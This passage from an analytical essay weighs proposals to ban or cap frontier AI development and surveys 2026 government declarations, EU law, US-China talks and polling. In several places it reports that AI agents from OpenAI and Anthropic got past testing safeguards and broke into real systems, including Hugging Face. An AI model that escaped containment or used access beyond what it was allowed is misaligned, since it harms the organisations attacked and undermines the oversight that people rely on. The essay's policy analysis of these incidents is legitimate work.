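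The concern that research would move elsewhere is still a strong objection, especially to a national ban. Critics assumed that countries would not all agree to a pause, and so far they have not. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill and other countries did nothing, some researchers and companies would probably leave the United States, and those least worried about safety might go first. The bill tries to address this by directing the American government to seek international agreements and use export controls. A treaty would leave companies fewer places to go, but secret state projects could continue.

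The third danger is that algorithms and chips would keep improving while a cap stopped developers from using the gains. In 2023, critics focused on chips, whose performance for a given price had been doubling every two and a half years. Algorithms now seem to matter more. If a three-year cap did not restrict research, better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 27 times as effective by the time it ended, and chips would offer about 2.3 times as much compute for the same money. A company with the same training budget as before could then immediately use about 62 times as much effective compute. While the cap was still in force, somebody could steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement.

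Larsen and colleagues reply that a limit followed by faster progress is worse than no limit only if the faster progress outweighs the time gained. States could also raise the cap gradually, but the critics doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule, particularly if countries outside the agreement were catching up. More recent proposals would reduce the later speed-up by restricting research and chip design as well as training. The critics had also expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause disrupted it. Progress has since accelerated without a pause, so going without one looks less safe than it did in 2023.

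### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

The measures that make a research ban harder to evade are also the most intrusive. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations, lie detectors and secure workplaces that ban phones. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Most of these methods would affect only specialists, but scanning chatbot conversations would affect anyone who uses a chatbot. AI systems would check users' requests and the models' answers to stop people from using existing models for banned research. If they examined a billion exchanges a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, people would have to review 100,000 innocent exchanges daily or leave the decisions to machines. Scher would automate the scanning by default and involve people only when necessary. That would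 protect privacy better, but users would still have to trust whoever decided what the system looked for.

Whoever enforces the limits would also gain power over a valuable technology. In 2023, critics of a pause feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more. They also accept that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and might expose secrets to foreign inspectors. Some safeguards would slow enforcement. For example, if an international judge had to approve each search, a secret project might use the delay to move its chips.

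Jerry Kaplan argues that a ban would also give up large benefits. AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it. More than a million people die on the roads every year, and he thinks self-driving vehicles could reduce the economic and social toll of accidents by 80 to 90 per cent. The MIRI draft makes exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so the road deaths are a poor argument against it. The vaccine example is a stronger argument if designing the vaccine would take a more capable general-purpose model, which the draft would prohibit.

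States could reduce these losses by allowing more exceptions. But each exception would make the limits easier to evade, because a developer could present a general-purpose model as a medical project. Inspectors would then have to examine the model's training data and test its other abilities, but Scher acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably establish an upper bound on a model's abilities.

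## What governments have accepted, and on what grounds

In the autumn of 2026, many governments said publicly that frontier AI was dangerous and that no country could manage it alone, but none of the joint declarations they signed would prohibit superintelligence or cap training compute.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the declaration with the widest support among governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the text, which is dated 21 September. They represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Press reports of 21 or 22 countries seem to count Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed.

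The leaders' main evidence is that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real computer systems without permission. They name no company, but the description matches the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The incidents are good evidence that containment is weak, and the leaders use them fairly, without claiming that any model resisted being stopped. They also cite warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could have signed, because the leaders mention neither superintelligence nor extinction and give no timeline.

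The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to the necessary expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

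The leaders call for "mandatory" tests, but they address this request to companies and do not say who would punish one that skipped them. Their proposed institution comes closest to a treaty, but crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting of governments, any of which could refuse to agree to a limit. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the declaration as a call for binding international oversight, but the declaration does not contain the word "binding".

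The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Not all of them were opposed. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. But the absence of the United States and China matters a great deal, because their companies build most frontier models. A country with no frontier developer loses little by asking for stricter tests, so its signature is better evidence of concern than of willingness to give anything up. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that no major power will restrain itself while its adversaries try to advance.

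### The September debates at the United Nations

The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared industry insiders' concerns about an existential risk, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A week later he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or stop autonomous models from getting round human safeguards, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Türk can put pressure on governments, but he cannot make commitments on their behalf.

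On the day of the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* by Aguirre (2026), a campaigner who wanted much more than pacing. Guterres's request is closer to a verified slowdown than to a prohibition, but it would need checks on compliance to count as a verified slowdown.

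On 23 September the heads of three AI companies addressed the Security Council at a meeting that France had convened. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman and Amodei also wanted to prevent any one company or country from monopolising AI's power, which is a reason for limits even if AI always does what it is told.

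Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that governments could not ignore the companies "because they are right", and promised that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Executives have commercial reasons to favour some rules over others, and established companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new ones. But these executives were describing their own products as dangerous, which suggests that the worry does not come only from outside the industry.

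Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to create a new global structure to constrain it. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI, warned against "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models. He did not defend global limits either, and his position is hard to reconcile with any treaty that restricts access to dangerous models.

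### Singapore's framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than the declaration his government had signed that week. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that states should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". According to Garekar, he listed three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by people who want to build weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

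Balakrishnan thinks it is "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. These are reasons to think a halt is unachievable, not that it would be unwise. He still wants "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do" and ways to intervene when they misbehave, so his position is closest to that of people who want red lines. Advocates of a prohibition can reply that the same rivalry would weaken his limits too, but a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, would require a superpower to give up far less than a halt would.

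A framework convention binds its members, but at first mostly to principles and joint institutions. Garekar mentions the UN convention on climate change as a model. States adopted it in 1992 but didn't agree on binding emissions cuts until the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol took another seven years to enter into force, and the United States never ratified it. Framework conventions aren't always this slow. The ozone agreements went from a framework to binding limits in two years. But for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, even two years would leave little room for delay.

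Balakrishnan also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chesterman and Hall (2026) had proposed an international AI agency in July in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, arguing that the technology's direction was too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. That argument could persuade governments that doubt AI will escape control, but it gives powerful states little reason to join.

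### The Paris declaration

President Macron hosted the next attempt, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six initial signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed alongside the governments. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

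The Paris signatories are much more explicit about the danger than the September leaders were. They name misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "model misalignment, including loss of control". Nine governments and several leading developers have therefore accepted in writing that loss of control is a risk worth preparing for, though they do not say how likely it is or when it might happen.

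The signatories promise that governments and companies will develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish results that are not sensitive, share warnings about serious incidents, and offer whistleblowers confidential channels. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise these standards, so the promise adds little in a country that has none. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to avoid it.

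The most concrete promise is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. But it would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff could already stop the test. They needed better monitoring and a rule about when to stop a test.

The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. A company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

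France also led a declaration on protecting children from AI. The United Arab Emirates joined it, along with dozens of other countries, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). More governments were evidently willing to sign a text about children than one about frontier models, though perhaps only because they expected it to affect fewer powerful companies.

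### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. In August 2026, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues described the two as moving further apart on AI governance (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

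Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

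An unwritten understanding can change behaviour, and two negotiating governments may prefer to keep the details private. But other states cannot check compliance, and either leader can later deny having made it. In 2024 the White House did put a narrower commitment in writing, after Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The incident channel may matter more than the guardrails. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company during a test, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack. The channel would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. It would not slow AI development, and Kratsios's remarks in September suggest that the American government does not want it to.

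### European law

European Union law has come closer to binding international limits than any of the declarations. The AI Act applies in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

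The Commission soon had a case in which to use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. These inquiries concern the break-ins, so the Commission can pursue them without taking a position on superintelligence.

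The EU may not have the authority to punish OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) cites some lawyers who argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the gap is serious, because AI agents can attack somebody without being on sale. OpenAI ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack on a model it did not intend to release.

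The EU AI Act also depends on companies wanting European customers. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal research would lose nothing by being barred from selling it. The Act requires developers to manage the risks of their models, but it does not limit how capable a model may be.

### Whether existing law and past treaties help

States might already have some obligations under existing international law. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has done similar work without a treaty. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he and other lawyers formed the Oxford Process, which wrote statements on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and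 infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each statement, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to address AI too.

The legal basis for this approach is that most international rules are not tied to a particular technology. For example, according to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all weapons. A state that used an AI agent to cripple another country's hospitals could therefore already be breaking the law.

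Lawyers could also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not wait for full scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. If this is a general rule of international law, a state's duty to protect life might oblige it to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. People who consider the risk real but uncertain could make this argument without having to show that disaster was likely. But governments dispute the principle's legal status, and a general duty to regulate would not give inspectors a limit on the size of training runs. Governments also disagree about which danger calls for precaution, and an American official could argue that the irreversible harm is falling behind China.

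Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both had supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories cited the bans on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. American opposition has so far kept that call from achieving much, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted in 2025.

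These precedents support different limits. International rules on infectious disease require governments to report dangerous outbreaks, much like the incident reporting that the September and Paris signatories want, but they do not stop anyone from doing something profitable. Nuclear inspections are more demanding. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls the inspectors' record extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. It still rejects the comparison with AI, partly because nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable risk from early on.

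The nuclear precedent also treats countries unequally. Its inspections are meant to stop countries without nuclear weapons from diverting civilian material to make them, while the established nuclear powers keep their arsenals. An AI agreement on the same lines would bind Kenya more tightly than the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect, because it bans the weapons for every member, including the United States, Russia and China. But armies that gave up chemical weapons could still fight with others, whereas a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would not think it had a substitute.

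### Public buy-in

Public opinion matters here because the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes "strong public buy-in" one of its two conditions for lifting a prohibition. Advocates therefore need a way to find out what people want. Americans are clearly uneasy about AI, but pollsters have asked them about different things.

| Poll of American adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
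| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether to develop superintelligence | 64% not until scientists agree it is safe and controllable |

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that majorities of both parties think so. But someone can think this because of job losses or chatbots for children and still oppose a treaty. The Quinnipiac question is about survival, but someone who is "somewhat concerned" might put the risk at 1 per cent, too low to justify the limits in the earlier example. The institute's question is the closest to the policy, but the institute is campaigning for that policy. None of the three polls included a question about what people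 would give up, or whether America should hold back if China did not.

Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which also gives the Quinnipiac figure, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each, so the result does not depend on one pollster's phrasing. These polls suggest that the buy-in condition is not met in the United States today. That would be a reason to keep a prohibition if one existed, but it is weaker evidence that Americans would support adopting one and accept the inspections and lost products it would bring.

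A treaty would also raise the question of whose public must agree before states lift a ban. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. If every member's public had to agree, the most nervous country would decide for all of them, but if a worldwide majority were enough, enthusiasm in Asia could outweigh American objections. The statement's signers do not choose between these rules.

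### The states' grounds and the campaigners'

| Proposal or law | Dangers named | Remedy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call by 20 countries and the Commission | Agents that get past safeguards, development that outpaces oversight | Testing, incident reports, perhaps an institution | None |
| Paris declaration | Misuse, misalignment, loss of control | Shared evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, warnings | None |
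| Singapore's proposal | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, social disruption | Framework convention, limits on autonomous systems | Binding if states adopt it |
| Trump and Xi's talks | AI outside human control | Dialogue, incident channel, unspecified guardrails | No treaty |
| EU AI Act | Risks from general-purpose models, including loss of control | Evaluation, market restrictions, fines | Binding on companies |
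| Miotti's campaign | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Worldwide prohibition | Binding if states adopt it |

Governments and campaigners propose different remedies, but both cite the break-ins of 2026, distrust self-regulation, and think the danger crosses borders. The main premise missing from the governments' texts is that superintelligence is near and would probably be fatal. Miotti's argument that governments should prohibit superintelligence now relies on that premise. Without it, testing and incident reports are a reasonable response to agents that broke into a few companies and that people were able to stop.

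It is hard to tell whether governments reject the premise or accept it and consider a prohibition unattainable. Balakrishnan's speech fits the second, at least for Singapore. Diplomats also drop anything that would lose them signatures, so a joint text may understate what its signers privately believe. If disbelief is the obstacle, better evidence about AI could change governments' positions. If the obstacle is rivalry between the United States and China, other governments may wait for those two to act first, however alarming the evidence becomes.

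Weaker premises have not been enough to produce binding limits between states either, as the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva showed. The European Union could act because its members had already given shared institutions the power to make and enforce laws. No comparable body has that power over the United States and China.
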